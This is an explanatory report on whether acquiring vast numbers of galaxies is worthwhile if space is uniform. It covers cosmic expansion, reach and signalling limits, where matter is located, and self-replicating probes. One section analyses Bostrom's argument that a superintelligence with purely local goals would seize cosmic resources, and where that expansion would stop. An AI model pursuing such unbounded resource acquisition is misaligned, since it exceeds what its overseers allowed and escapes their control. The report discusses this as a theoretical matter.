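# Are cosmic-scale resources worth acquiring if space is much the same everywhere, and what would agency scale with?

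## The question and the background it needs

Cosmic-scale resources are the matter and energy of many galaxies, which a civilisation might one day use. Nobody can use them now, but known physics does not seem to forbid travel between galaxies. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that some 20 billion galaxies lie within reach of something that leaves Earth today at close to the speed of light. A civilisation that settled them all would hold billions of times the matter and energy of the Milky Way.

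Those galaxies seem to be much alike. Cosmologists assume that the universe is the same at every position and in every direction when averaged over large enough volumes, and Davis (2025) judges in *The Expanding Universe* that observation supports this assumption. In this report, space is "undifferentiated" if no region offers anything that another lacks, so that only the quantity held matters. In such a universe, a civilisation with one galaxy would already have a sample of everything, which raises the question of what it would gain by owning a billion.

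The question is partly about value, or whether more of the same is worth having, and partly about agency, the capacity to bring about the outcomes one aims at. More resources might let their owner do things that someone with fewer could not, or they might only let the owner do the same things in more places.

### The argument from astronomical waste

The best-known case for wanting the whole stock of cosmic resources is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper starts from the fact that stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light. Energy that could have supported worthwhile lives irreversibly turns into useless heat.

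He then estimates how many lives a delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would forgo. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumes that advanced machinery around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer. That gives 10^25 simulated minds per star, or 10^38 across the supercluster at any one time. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay forgoes about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

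Bostrom concludes from this that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, though the argument seems to support haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would lose everything. He estimates that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of a billion-year lifespan is ten million years.

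Later estimates strengthen the case for caution. Ord calculates that the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of those reachable. At that rate, losing 1% would take about 50 million years. A year's delay would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of success by one part in five billion. Ord also points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a civilisation that could release even a fair fraction of the remaining energy would lose little from the starlight emitted before it arrived. The unused starlight that Bostrom begins with is therefore probably the least important part of the loss. His argument depends on the difference between getting the galaxies eventually and never getting them.

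Bostrom reaches his totals by working out what one star could support and multiplying by the number of stars. He can multiply this way because the stars are much the same, so sameness doesn't count against the method. If a billion good lives around one star are worth having, then on a view that simply adds lives up, a billion equally good lives around an identical star are worth having too. Bostrom says explicitly that he needs such a view, but it only has to hold for a substantial part of the good. Another part, such as variety, might get harder to increase as the population grows, and his conclusion would still hold.

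Millidge (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, puts the same assumption in physical terms. If the ability to realise one's values is proportional to the free energy (energy still able to do work) one can use, then every galaxy allowed to slip out of reach is a loss of potential value. The premise at issue is that value or capability keeps rising with resources, all the way up to billions of galaxies. Value and capability need not rise together. A civilisation might fill its billionth galaxy with good lives without becoming more capable, or it might become more capable but have nothing left worth doing with the extra power.

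Civilisations may not want so much. Centauri Dreams, a site on interstellar research, describes a study in which the NASA scientist Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues modelled a human population that grows to 30 billion, with a high standard of living everywhere. On solar power, that civilisation would use much less energy than the sunlight falling on its planet, and Kopparapu infers that civilisations may feel no pressure to spread across the galaxy. It seems right that needs like ours can be met with that little energy, and this removes one motive for expansion. But it has little bearing on a civilisation that wants as many good lives as possible, because that civilisation could always use more resources.

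### Expansion, and why some galaxies are out of reach

Distant galaxies are receding from the Milky Way, and one that is twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Davis writes this relation, the Hubble–Lemaître law, as v = HD, where v is the speed of recession, D the distance and H the rate of expansion. The galaxies recede because the space between them is growing, not because they are flying outward through space from a centre. Ord compares them to marks on a rubber band as it stretches.

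In the late 1990s astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they called the cause dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, its density stays constant as matter thins out, so it comes to dominate, and the distances between far-apart galaxies eventually double about every 12 billion years.

That doubling puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. On a map where the galaxies stay fixed and only the scale changes, a light signal covers one light-year of space each year, but each light-year becomes a smaller piece of the map as the scale grows. Once distances double every 12 billion years, the signal crosses half as much of the map in each such period as it did in the one before. Because a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one, the signal covers only a finite part of the map even if it travels forever. Everything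 inside that limit is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. A spacecraft is slower than light, so it can reach less of it.

*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) gives the limit as an integral. If a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t, set to 1 today, and c is the speed of light, then the greatest distance on the map is the integral of c/a(t) over all future time, or about 16.6 billion light-years. Olson treats this distance as a fixed total that time in flight and time waiting for a reply from home both use up. Colonists who settle near the edge have used nearly all of it when they arrive.

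Gravity holds the Local Group together while space expands around it. The group consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small companions, about 55 galaxies in all. Ord calculates that after roughly 150 billion years, no signal from the Local Group will be able to reach any other group. Settlements in different groups could continue after that date, but they could no longer interact.

The standard model may be wrong about dark energy, and the evidence against it has grown during 2026. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports on a catalogue of exploding stars which suggests that dark energy changes over time. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covers the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey, which do not quite fit the leading theory either. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports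 that some of the new data allow a remote possibility that the expansion will one day reverse and the universe will collapse. The effect on reach depends on how far any fading goes. If expansion keeps accelerating, but more gently, Ord expects the picture to stay roughly as above, with a finite number of reachable galaxies. If acceleration stops for good but expansion continues, that number is no longer finite, while a collapse would limit the time available to reach them.

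### Probes, and the scale of a civilisation

The usual proposal for settling other galaxies is to send self-replicating probes rather than ships carrying a whole population. Each probe lands on an asteroid or planet, builds a settlement and more probes from local material, and sends the new probes on. As *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts, Bracewell suggested autonomous messenger probes as an alternative to interstellar radio, and Tipler later argued that self-reproducing ones could explore the whole Galaxy. Because the probes replicate, the sender has to build only the first generation. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates that they would fill the Galaxy in between 4 million and 300 million years, which is short compared with the life of a star.

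For journeys between galaxies, Millidge imagines probes of about 50 tonnes moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light, with 100 or 1,000 aimed at each galaxy because most would probably fail. Launching these trillions of probes would take only about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. The engineering is speculative, as Millidge admits, and the hardest part is building a machine that still works after billions of years in flight. Sagan and Newman also warned that replicators without restraints could spread through the Galaxy like an infection, and thought advanced civilisations might refuse to build them. But if Millidge's energy estimate is even roughly right, even a small benefit could justify the energy spent, so the energy required is unlikely to decide whether distant galaxies are worth acquiring.

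Writers on this subject rank civilisations by the power they use, on a scale devised by the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. In Ord's version, a planetary civilisation uses all the sunlight that reaches its planet, which for Earth is about 2×10^17 watts. A stellar civilisation uses the whole output of its star, about 4×10^26 watts for the Sun, perhaps by surrounding it with a swarm of collectors (a Dyson sphere). A galactic civilisation uses the output of every star in its galaxy, about 4×10^37 watts. Ord adds a last level for the reachable universe, a billion times higher than the galactic level. Humanity today uses about 12 trillion watts, a ten-thousandth of the planetary level.

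### Three reasons to want more

A civilisation might want another galaxy to use for what it values, to become more capable, or to keep the galaxy from a rival. The sameness of space affects each of these motives differently, but people often argue for expansion as if they were a single motive.

How useful another galaxy is depends on the aim. If the aim is to add more of something valuable, such as Bostrom's worthwhile lives, an identical galaxy is as useful as the last one, even if it loses contact. Millidge observes that the decision to settle galaxies too distant to send anything back depends on whether one cares about a civilisation one can never meet. Someone who does care loses nothing by the separation. But if the aim is discovery, or a single great work, sameness is a serious problem, because there is little new to learn from a second galaxy and the work needs doing only once.

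It is harder to show that more space would make an agent more capable. Resources make people more capable partly because places differ. If one region has metal and another has grain, trade lets both do more. Space that is much the same everywhere offers no such gains, and having more of it helps an agent only if the parts can work together. A galaxy from which no signal can return could be full of good lives, but it would add nothing to the power of the civilisation that settled it. By Ord's reckoning, no signal can return from beyond half the reachable distance, which is where most of the reachable volume lies.

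If space is much the same everywhere, rivals have little reason to fight over any particular galaxy, because an equally good one may be free nearby and none holds the equivalent of a strait or an oilfield. But sameness does not limit how much a rival wants in total, and a civilisation that would be content with one galaxy might still dread what a cruel neighbour would do with a billion. The value of keeping a galaxy from a rival depends on the rival's plans for it, and hardly at all on the owner's. An early lead may also matter. *Space Races: Settling the Universe Fast*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concludes that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely.

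### The order of the judgement

Deciding whether cosmic-scale resources are worth acquiring then means following a chain of conversions, each starting with the quantity the previous one produced.

The first question is whether space is much the same everywhere. If regions differ in some way that matters, a civilisation should care which galaxies it gets, and a simple count of matter will mislead it. If they do not, the next step is to establish how much matter lies within reach and how much of that can ever be used for one project. Matter and energy then have to be turned into something useful. Computation is the natural common measure, since it can serve almost any aim and physics sets a minimum energy for some of its steps.

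The conversion from computation to agency is the least certain. If each doubling of computation adds a fixed amount to what a civilisation can bring about, expanding from one galaxy to a billion would add about thirty times that amount, because a billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. If capability instead rises in proportion to computation, it would grow a billionfold. Bostrom's argument does not depend on which is true, because he holds that computation is valuable when it runs minds whose lives go well, whether or not it makes anyone more powerful.

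After that comes the question of how valuable the result is. The answer depends on whether one thinks that twice as much is always twice as good or that value approaches a ceiling. Competition with rivals comes last, because a civilisation cannot say how much it should give up to win a galaxy until it knows what the galaxy is worth to itself and to its rivals.

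## Checking whether space really is undifferentiated

The idea that space is undifferentiated combines four claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The simplest is that every region has the same ingredients in the same proportions. People may also mean that no location gives its holder a strategic advantage, that distant regions hold no information a civilisation couldn't get at home, or that any tonne of matter can replace any other. For example, two galaxies could have identical ingredients even if one is next to a rival civilisation or contains the only other planet with life.

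Whether space is undifferentiated depends on the scale considered. A planet is very different from the vacuum around it, but a civilisation deciding whether to take a billion galaxies needs to know whether the billionth would differ from those it already has.

### What regions are made of

*Statistical properties and cosmological applications of fast radio bursts* (2024) puts ordinary matter at about 5% of the contents of the universe, dark matter at 26% and dark energy at 69%. Nobody knows how to build anything from dark matter or dark energy, so the resources considered here are ordinary matter.

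Ordinary matter started out nearly the same everywhere, as hydrogen and helium. *Deconstructing the cosmic baryon distribution with fast radio bursts* (Konar, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes 76% hydrogen and 24% helium by mass. Stars then made nearly all the heavier elements and turned some of the hydrogen into helium. *The Contribution of Stars, Dust, Neutral Gas and Supermassive Black Holes* (D'Silva, Driver and colleagues, 2026) uses a helium share of 27% for the Milky Way. For gas with the Sun's mix of elements, it assumes that dust has about 0.7% of the mass of the hydrogen.

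A probe that needs iron, silicon or carbon should therefore head for a galaxy rather than the gas between galaxies. Which large galaxy it goes to matters less, because stars have been making heavy elements in all of them for billions of years. Even the gas outside galaxies contains some heavy elements, and *Probing the cosmic web with fast radio bursts* (2026) describes it as partly a store of enriched material that galaxies have thrown out.

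Galaxies also gather into clusters with large gaps between them, so regions look alike only when they are big enough. Howlett, Giani and colleagues (2026), in *The scale of homogeneity in DESI Data Release 1*, measured how big they must be, using nearly five million galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of some galaxies). They drew spheres of increasing radius around each galaxy and counted the neighbours inside. If galaxies were spread evenly, the count would grow as the cube of the radius. Clustering makes it grow more slowly at small radii, with an exponent below 3. Howlett and colleagues treated the distribution as uniform once the exponent reached 2.97, which is within 1% of 3.

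The galaxies passed that threshold at radii of roughly 450 to 690 million light-years, depending on their type and distance. Galaxies form where matter is densest, so they are spread less evenly than matter as a whole. For all matter, the researchers inferred a radius of about 190 to 330 million light-years. The radius is largest for the most recent period because gravity keeps pulling matter into clumps. The threshold concerns how the average count grows, so two particular spheres may still differ by more than 1%.

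These distances are small compared with the reachable universe, which has about 14,000 times the volume of a sphere of the largest size Howlett and colleagues found. By Ord's count of reachable galaxies, each sphere of that size would contain about 1.4 million galaxies.

Sylos Labini and Antal dispute the result. Using the same data in 2025, they found no transition to uniformity out to about 1.9 billion light-years. Researchers correct for a survey's edges and gaps by comparing the real counts with a catalogue of randomly placed points, but Sylos Labini and Antal object that this comparison guarantees a uniform answer. Howlett and colleagues tested this objection on deliberately uneven artificial universes. Their method detected the unevenness unless the observer was in a special place, such as the centre of a giant void. They suspect that Sylos Labini and Antal mistook gaps in the survey's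 coverage for real structure, but they did not rerun the rival analysis.

Howlett and colleagues seem to have the better case, though a more complete survey would make a fairer test. If they are wrong, one very large region could hold much more matter than another, but both would hold the same kind of matter.

### Where the matter is

Most ordinary matter is outside galaxies. Connor, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *A gas-rich cosmic web revealed by the partitioning of the missing baryons*, located it with fast radio bursts, flashes of radio waves from distant galaxies that typically last milliseconds. Free electrons along the way delay the lower frequencies more than the higher ones, so the spread in arrival times gives the number of electrons the burst has passed. The gas between galaxies is almost completely ionised (its electrons have come loose from their atoms), so the electron count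 is a good measure of the amount of gas.

Connor and colleagues used 69 bursts from known galaxies. Bursts from beyond a modest distance always arrived with a substantial delay. That would be surprising if the gas sat mostly in clumps around galaxies, because many lines of sight would miss the clumps. They concluded that about 76% of ordinary matter lies between galaxies and outside their haloes, give or take about ten percentage points. They combined this with X-ray and other observations to estimate that another 9% is hot gas in groups and clusters of galaxies, and about 1% is cold gas inside galaxies. Stars and their remnants probably account for 4–7%, and at most 9%.

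Other methods give similar results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 124 bursts and found more than 90% of ordinary matter in diffuse ionised gas (*Constraining the Baryon Fraction in Extragalactic Diffuse Ionized Gas*). D'Silva and colleagues used the light of about 800,000 galaxies and found that stars, neutral gas, dust and large black holes within the galaxies' visible extent make up about 5% of ordinary matter, up from about 1% twelve billion years ago.

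So a civilisation that counts its resources in galaxies leaves out most of the matter. It may be right to do so, because the gas is very thin. Ordinary matter averages about one proton per four cubic metres across the universe. At that density, a machine would have to sweep about five million cubic light-years to collect the mass of Jupiter.

The gas is also unevenly spread. On large scales, matter forms a web of sheets and filaments around emptier voids. According to *Probing the cosmic web with fast radio bursts*, the sheets and filaments fill a quarter to a half of the volume but hold half to three-quarters of the mass. In *Baryons in the Darkest Sites of the Universe*, Sharma, Ravi and colleagues (2026) made the first measurement of ordinary matter inside voids and found about 60% less than the cosmic average, though with a wide margin of error. At that density, the machine would have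 to sweep about 13 million cubic light-years to collect Jupiter's mass.

Matter varies in how hard it is to collect, which weakens the claim that any tonne can replace any other. Hydrogen atoms are interchangeable once a factory has collected them. But a tonne of asteroid material is ready to use, a tonne of a star's matter must first be lifted out of a deep gravitational well, and a tonne of gas spread through a cosmic void may never be worth collecting.

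Large black holes also make space less uniform. In estimating their masses, D'Silva and colleagues assume that matter falling into one radiates about 10% of its mass as energy, more than a hundred times the share that stars give off as light. A tonne of gas near a large black hole could therefore be a much better fuel than a tonne elsewhere, if someone could build machinery to capture the radiation. But most large galaxies seem to have such a black hole at the centre, so a second galaxy would provide more of this fuel and nothing new.

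### Cold places and bright places

Some writers on the far future think the area around a star is a terrible place for a computer. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so with the same energy a machine at 3 kelvin (three degrees above absolute zero) could erase about a hundred times as many bits as one at room temperature. A machine that rarely erased bits would need very little energy, and heat and noise would limit it more than its energy supply. On this view, the best sites are small cold bodies far from any star, such as planets that have drifted away from their systems. Moving the Sun's planets outward and cooling them might take more resources than the resulting computation would be worth.

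Their opponents argue from ecology that whatever copies itself fastest becomes most common, even if it is wasteful, and that copying is fastest where matter and energy are plentiful. A thin film of microbes could catch sunlight with much less material than a forest, but trees grow tall because each has to get above its neighbours. Fish do live in the deep sea, but the sunlit surface of the ocean supports far more life. If cold computers are like deep-sea fish, most of what a civilisation builds will still be near stars.

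Advocates of cold computing answer that the gap in ability would be larger than the comparison suggests. In their model, the amount of computation a given mass can do rises without limit as its temperature approaches absolute zero, so a few cold machines could outperform any number of warm ones.

That model requires nearly perfect reversible computers, which nobody has built. The computers also couldn't cool below about 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, without using energy for refrigeration. The ecological argument depends on competition, because an owner without rivals wouldn't have to fill the bright places first. It could put its factories near stars and its computers in the dark.

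Either way, the dispute is mainly about where to build within a galaxy. A large galaxy has billions of stars and vast dark spaces between them, so it can provide both kinds of site. Moving to the voids would gain little, because the leftover radiation is just as warm there as at the edge of a galaxy. A civilisation that wants colder surroundings could wait, since the expansion of space cools that radiation everywhere. The gas in the voids may be as hot as a million degrees, by Sharma and colleagues' estimate, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Locating the missing baryons in the warm-hot intergalactic medium*, infer that about 37% of all ordinary matter is intergalactic gas at around 2.4 million degrees, but gas this thin would barely warm a computer.

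### Whether any location gives an advantage

On the largest scale, there is no centre to capture. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, models expanding civilisations as spheres that start at random points and grow at the same speed. This simple geometry depends on large-scale uniformity and on Olson's assumption that every ambitious civilisation faces about the same practical limit on spacecraft speed. Under these assumptions, a civilisation that starts here is no better placed than one that starts a billion light-years away.

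Location matters much more at the beginning. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever controls a swarm of solar collectors would control the long-term future, because no economy confined to the Earth could compete. This advantage would come from position, since the Sun is the only star within practical reach. It would weaken once other groups could settle other stars, unless the first group had used its lead to stop them.

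Some starting points are also richer than others. The most massive galaxies form where filaments of the cosmic web meet. A civilisation that arose in a large cluster there would have hundreds or thousands of galaxies gravitationally bound to its own, far more than the Local Group holds. Once a civilisation has started somewhere, the remaining difference between galaxies is their distance from it. It can reach a nearer galaxy sooner and exchange more messages with it. If other civilisations are also expanding, it matters too whether a galaxy lies on the border with one of them or deep inside the civilisation's own territory.

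### What a distant region could teach

The laws of physics appear to be the same everywhere, so a civilisation could learn them without leaving home. It could also learn a lot about distant places by observing them. Howlett and colleagues used a four-metre telescope in Arizona to map millions of galaxies. Cosmologists can also study voids without owning them. Voids are especially useful because the matter in them has changed so little that, as Sharma and colleagues point out, they preserve information about the universe's initial conditions.

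Visiting would still reveal details that a telescope can't resolve, but the value of visiting more places depends on how quickly those details become repetitive. If a civilisation wants to know an average, such as how often planets form around a certain kind of star, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples. Studying 10,000 galaxies instead of one would make the estimate a hundred times as precise, and another hundredfold improvement would take 100 million galaxies.

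Something that occurs once in a billion galaxies would probably never turn up in the Milky Way, but about twenty examples should be within reach. Life might be this rare. As Olson notes, searches of nearby stars and galaxies have found no sign of another intelligence. A planet with its own life would have billions of years of history that nobody could work out from physics, and an alien civilisation would have even more. The claim that distant regions hold no new information is therefore roughly right for a typical galaxy, but it could be badly wrong for a few. Nobody knows in advance which ones, so a civilisation has a reason to explore very widely, though this is a weaker reason to take possession of everything it explores.

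### Differences that inhabitants create

Even if regions start out alike, their inhabitants may not stay alike. Plankton, the small organisms that drift in water, are a well-known example in ecology. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how so many species can live in the same water while competing for the same few nutrients. Ecological theory predicts that a species even slightly better at getting a shared resource will eventually drive out the others. Yet the top few metres of the ocean are close to a well-mixed soup, as Hakai Magazine's *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?* puts it, and contain thousands of species.

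Hutchinson suggested that the competition never finishes because the weather changes conditions before any species can win. Later research confirmed that outside disturbances can allow many species to persist. Ecologists also found, in models and long laboratory experiments, that interactions between species can make their populations rise and fall irregularly, with no final winner. Cloern and Dufford (2005), in *Phytoplankton community ecology*, credit Hutchinson with anticipating the solution, since he recognised that more than competition for resources shapes these communities.

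Millidge uses plankton to answer the fear that intense competition among many AI systems would leave only identical ones that care about nothing except reproducing. His answer relies mainly on what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which a species' advantage shrinks as it becomes more common because others gain more by specialising against it. Each new species also creates opportunities for others that can eat it, avoid it or live on what it leaves behind. And no organism has enough energy to be good at everything. A uniform environment can therefore fill up with very different inhabitants.

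This shows that a uniform environment need not have uniform inhabitants, but not that a billion settled galaxies would become a billion different places. Plankton constantly meet competitors, so a successful strategy soon leads to others that counter it. Settlements in separate groups of galaxies would interact rarely, and eventually never. Any differences between them would come from gradual divergence or different starting aims, and whatever settled a galaxy first might keep it unchallenged.

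A civilisation could also prevent much of the variation. Unlike plankton, which can't control their mutations, it could send the same design everywhere and check carefully for copying errors. Then there would be no other species to respond to the dominant one. Even independent civilisations might end up with much the same technology, since the physics is the same everywhere. Lasting differences between them would more likely be in their goals, art or history.

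Some of the variety among plankton may come from differences in their surroundings, because even in well-mixed water, light fades with depth and conditions change with the seasons. Variety among species also doesn't always mean variety at larger scales. Individual species can rise and fall unpredictably while the total mass of algae follows a fairly regular pattern. Similarly, settled galaxies could have different histories but use about the same amount of energy.

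### Trade and choice in a uniform universe

Most trade in raw materials would be local, because it depends on differences between places. Iron is plentiful near an asteroid belt and scarce in a void, so shipments within a galaxy or to its outskirts might be worthwhile. But there would be no reason to send hydrogen across millions of light-years to a galaxy that already has plenty. Designs, discoveries and works of art would be better to trade, because they can differ between galaxies with the same raw materials and can be sent as light.

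Owners who cared about distance to different degrees could also gain by trading claims to different places. *Stratified Utopia 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which resources near the Earth serve ordinary human values and distant galaxies serve more exotic ones. Someone who wants a thriving community close to home would give up little under this division, and so would someone who wants enormous quantities of a particular kind of structure and doesn't care where they are. One objection is that many people would care about distant galaxies too, for instance because they wanted to fill them with happy lives, so many competing aims would have to share the far regions.

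At equal distance, though, large parcels would be alike enough for claimants to divide them by drawing lots. A single small patch might contain a cluster or a void, but two parcels of a million galaxies each would be much closer to equal. For smaller parcels, it would be fairer to divide by usable mass than by volume.

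## Working out how much can be reached, and how much can be used together

The number of reachable galaxies depends on how far a probe can travel. Ord puts the radius of the reachable universe at 16.5 billion light-years, almost the same as Olson's 16.6 billion. He multiplies the volume within that radius by a published estimate of galaxy density, roughly one galaxy per cube ten million light-years on a side, and gets 17.5 billion galaxies. He rounds this to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, also uses 20 billion. Rougher estimates that leave out dwarf galaxies run from 1 billion to 10 billion.

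Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a galaxy, so it is less serious than it looks. Ord notes that if astronomers find many more faint galaxies, the count will rise but the average galaxy will be fainter. The amount of usable matter is more uncertain. He puts the number of reachable stars between 10^21 and 10^23.

### How reach depends on speed

A probe travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light covers that same fraction of the distance light would. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so at 10% of the speed of light (0.1c), a civilisation can reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can reach. At 0.9c it can reach 73%, and at 0.99c, 97%.

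Keeping up a constant speed is hard, though, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts through it, relative to the galaxies it passes. The effect is large over billions of light-years. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic, 2017) gives the reach of probes launched at three speeds as 4.0, 7.6 and 13.3 billion light-years. The table converts those distances into shares of the reachable universe and compares them with the shares at constant speed.

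| Launch speed | Share reached at constant speed | Share reached by coasting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 12.5% | about 1.5% |
| 0.8c | 51% | about 10% |
| 0.99c | 97% | about 53% |

A civilisation can avoid most of this loss by travelling in short hops. A probe stops at a galaxy a few million light-years away and builds a settlement, which launches new probes at full speed. Olson cites simulations in which every newly settled galaxy sends craft to all the galaxies within some range, and the edge of the settled region moves outward at a nearly constant speed. But distant galaxies are then settled by a long line of descendants rather than by a probe from home, so every settlement along the way has to keep to the plan. A probe that coasts the whole way also needs less fuel to stop, because it has already slowed down.

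A probe travelling at 0.02c can reach a region only about 330 million light-years in radius, which is small enough for local clusters and voids to affect the total. Below about 0.002c, a probe launched from the Earth's position may never leave the Milky Way.

### What waiting costs

The radius of the reachable universe currently shrinks by about one light-year per year, or one part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks by three times that fraction each year. This is where Ord's figure of one part in five billion per year comes from.

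The loss becomes serious only after about a billion years of waiting. Ord calculates that about 20% of the galaxies would be lost by then. After ten billion years, about 80% would be lost. These percentages are nearly the same for any probe speed above 0.02c.

Since reach is so sensitive to speed, a slight increase in probe speed can make up for a long delay. A civilisation with 0.9c probes could wait a million years and still reach just as far if it used the time to get them to 0.90006c. For a wait of 100 million years, it would need to get them to 0.906c. This assumes that nobody else takes the galaxies in the meantime and that the civilisation survives the wait. If either is in serious doubt, that is a far stronger reason to leave early than the expansion of space.

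A civilisation also doesn't need to hurry to reach galaxies while their stars still shine, because small stars can burn for trillions of years. Ord finds that probes moving at a constant speed would arrive at half of the galaxies they can ever reach within 30 billion years, and at 99% within 100 billion.

### How much of the civilisation can talk to its home

Olson works out how many settlements would be too far away to report back, starting from a fixed travel limit of 16.6 billion light-years, which he calls Rmax. All distances here are on the fixed map.

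Suppose a probe travels at a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, and founds a settlement at distance R. During the flight, light could have covered R/v, so the flight uses up that much of the budget. A signal home uses up another R, the reply from home uses R again, and so on. If the two places can exchange exactly n signals, each sent in answer to the one before, the costs add up to the whole budget:

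R/v + nR = Rmax

Solving for R gives the greatest distance at which n signals are possible:

R = v × Rmax / (1 + vn)

With n = 0 this is v × Rmax, the furthest the probe can ever get. Dividing the distance for n signals by that furthest distance leaves 1/(1 + vn). Cubing it gives the share of the final volume, and so of the settled galaxies, that can exchange at least n signals with home:

1/(1 + vn)^3

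The next table applies this to 0.9c. The last column takes Ord's 20 billion galaxies as the number light could reach.

| Signals possible | Greatest distance (billion light-years) | Share of the settled volume | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 14.9 | 100% | 15 billion |
| At least one | 7.9 | 15% | 2.1 billion |
| At least two (a signal and a reply) | 5.3 | 4.6% | 660 million |
| At least ten | 1.5 | 0.1% | 15 million |

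So about 85% of the galaxies that this civilisation settles can never send a signal home. This share rises with the speed of expansion, from half at about 0.26c towards seven-eighths near the speed of light. But faster probes also bring more galaxies into contact, so a civilisation that values contact should not slow down to reduce that share. At 0.26c, only about 180 million galaxies could send a signal home, less than a tenth of the number at 0.9c.

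The practical limits must be closer than the calculated ones, because a signal from exactly 7.9 billion light-years away, for example, would take forever to arrive and would grow fainter and more stretched out without limit. The number n is the number of turns in a conversation, not the amount said. A settlement at the two-signal distance could broadcast home for about 12 billion years before it was cut off. Home would learn an enormous amount about it, but could hardly ever ask a question and hear the answer.

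Nearby galaxies could exchange far more signals with the Milky Way than distant ones could. Olson calculates that NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group at six million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770. Roughly half of these would fit into the first 12 billion years, and after that each crossing would take longer than the last. The nearest separate group of galaxies, 11 million light-years away, could exchange about 1,510 signals with us, and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, about 70. Expansion doesn't limit the number of exchanges within a group or cluster that gravity holds together.

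These results depend on the standard model of dark energy only through Rmax. The shares in the table depend only on v and n, so a revised estimate of Rmax would not change them. If expansion continued but permanently stopped accelerating, conversation would have no limit either.

In some models, the universe has a substantial chance of eventually collapsing. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a simple model of changing dark energy to recent data, including galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). The model gives a 93.8% probability that dark energy has a negative minimum, which would eventually reverse the expansion. That figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions, so it is not the overall probability that the universe will collapse. *Probing departures from ΛCDM by late-time datasets* (2025) finds only moderate evidence for changing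 dark energy and concludes that the standard cosmological model is still statistically robust. DESI's next major data release, expected in 2027, should help settle whether dark energy is changing.

### Whether an agent that only cares about home would take it all

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an agent with purely local goals would want the resources of the cosmos. He imagines a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways to run the planet, and to build ever stronger fortifications around it. An agent that wanted only a fixed number of objects could use extra resources to keep checking that it had really made them. Each of these uses has steeply diminishing returns. But once probes copy themselves, acquiring more resources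 takes very little effort, so even a tiny return might justify it.

Olson quotes the passage and replies that such an agent's returns fall to exactly zero beyond the one-signal distance, rather than just diminishing, because no result that a settlement computed there could ever reach home. Launching a probe always uses some resources, so the agent should stop expanding at that distance.

The reply seems to cover fortifications as well. Suppose the agent builds a fort beyond the one-signal distance to stop invaders. By the time the builders arrive, nothing leaving that place can reach home, so any invader that could threaten home must already have passed. The fort would therefore protect nothing the agent cares about.

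At 0.9c, this limit removes 85% of the galaxies the agent could settle, but it leaves 2.1 billion. The agent would still have a reason to expand across a vast region, so Bostrom's basic claim that local goals can lead to cosmic expansion still holds. But a galaxy's value to this agent falls with distance well before it reaches zero at the limit. A settlement near the limit could send back answers only to questions that had reached it by the time it arrived, and it would have no time to build a large computer first. A settlement in a nearby galaxy could work on new questions from home for billions of years.

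The agent might also have trouble stopping its expansion. Its probes would reach the one-signal distance billions of years after launch, but an order to halt, sent at the speed of light, would have to leave home less than a billion years after the first launch to overtake 0.9c probes in time. It would be safer to build the limit into the probes from the start, although a copying error could still remove it.

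Olson points out that expansion could easily continue without any benefit to home. It would carry on if each settlement found its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, even as values changed. So the limit is where a consistent, home-centred agent would want to stop, which may be quite different from where its descendants do stop.

### Bringing energy home

Information can travel home as a faint signal. A project that needs power at home has to move energy or matter, and that is much harder. One plan would turn distant galaxies into power stations:

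1. Probes settle a galaxy and copy themselves until they control most of its matter.
2. Their machines lift gas out of the stars and feed it to rapidly spinning black holes, each with 100 million to 10 billion times the mass of the Sun. The gas heats up and shines as it spirals in. The plan assumes that this releases 30–40% of the gas's mass as energy, close to the theoretical maximum of 42%. Starlight would be too slow as well as too weak, since stars take billions of years to burn.
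3. Collectors around the black holes capture the radiation and convert it into a narrow beam at a wavelength chosen before launch.
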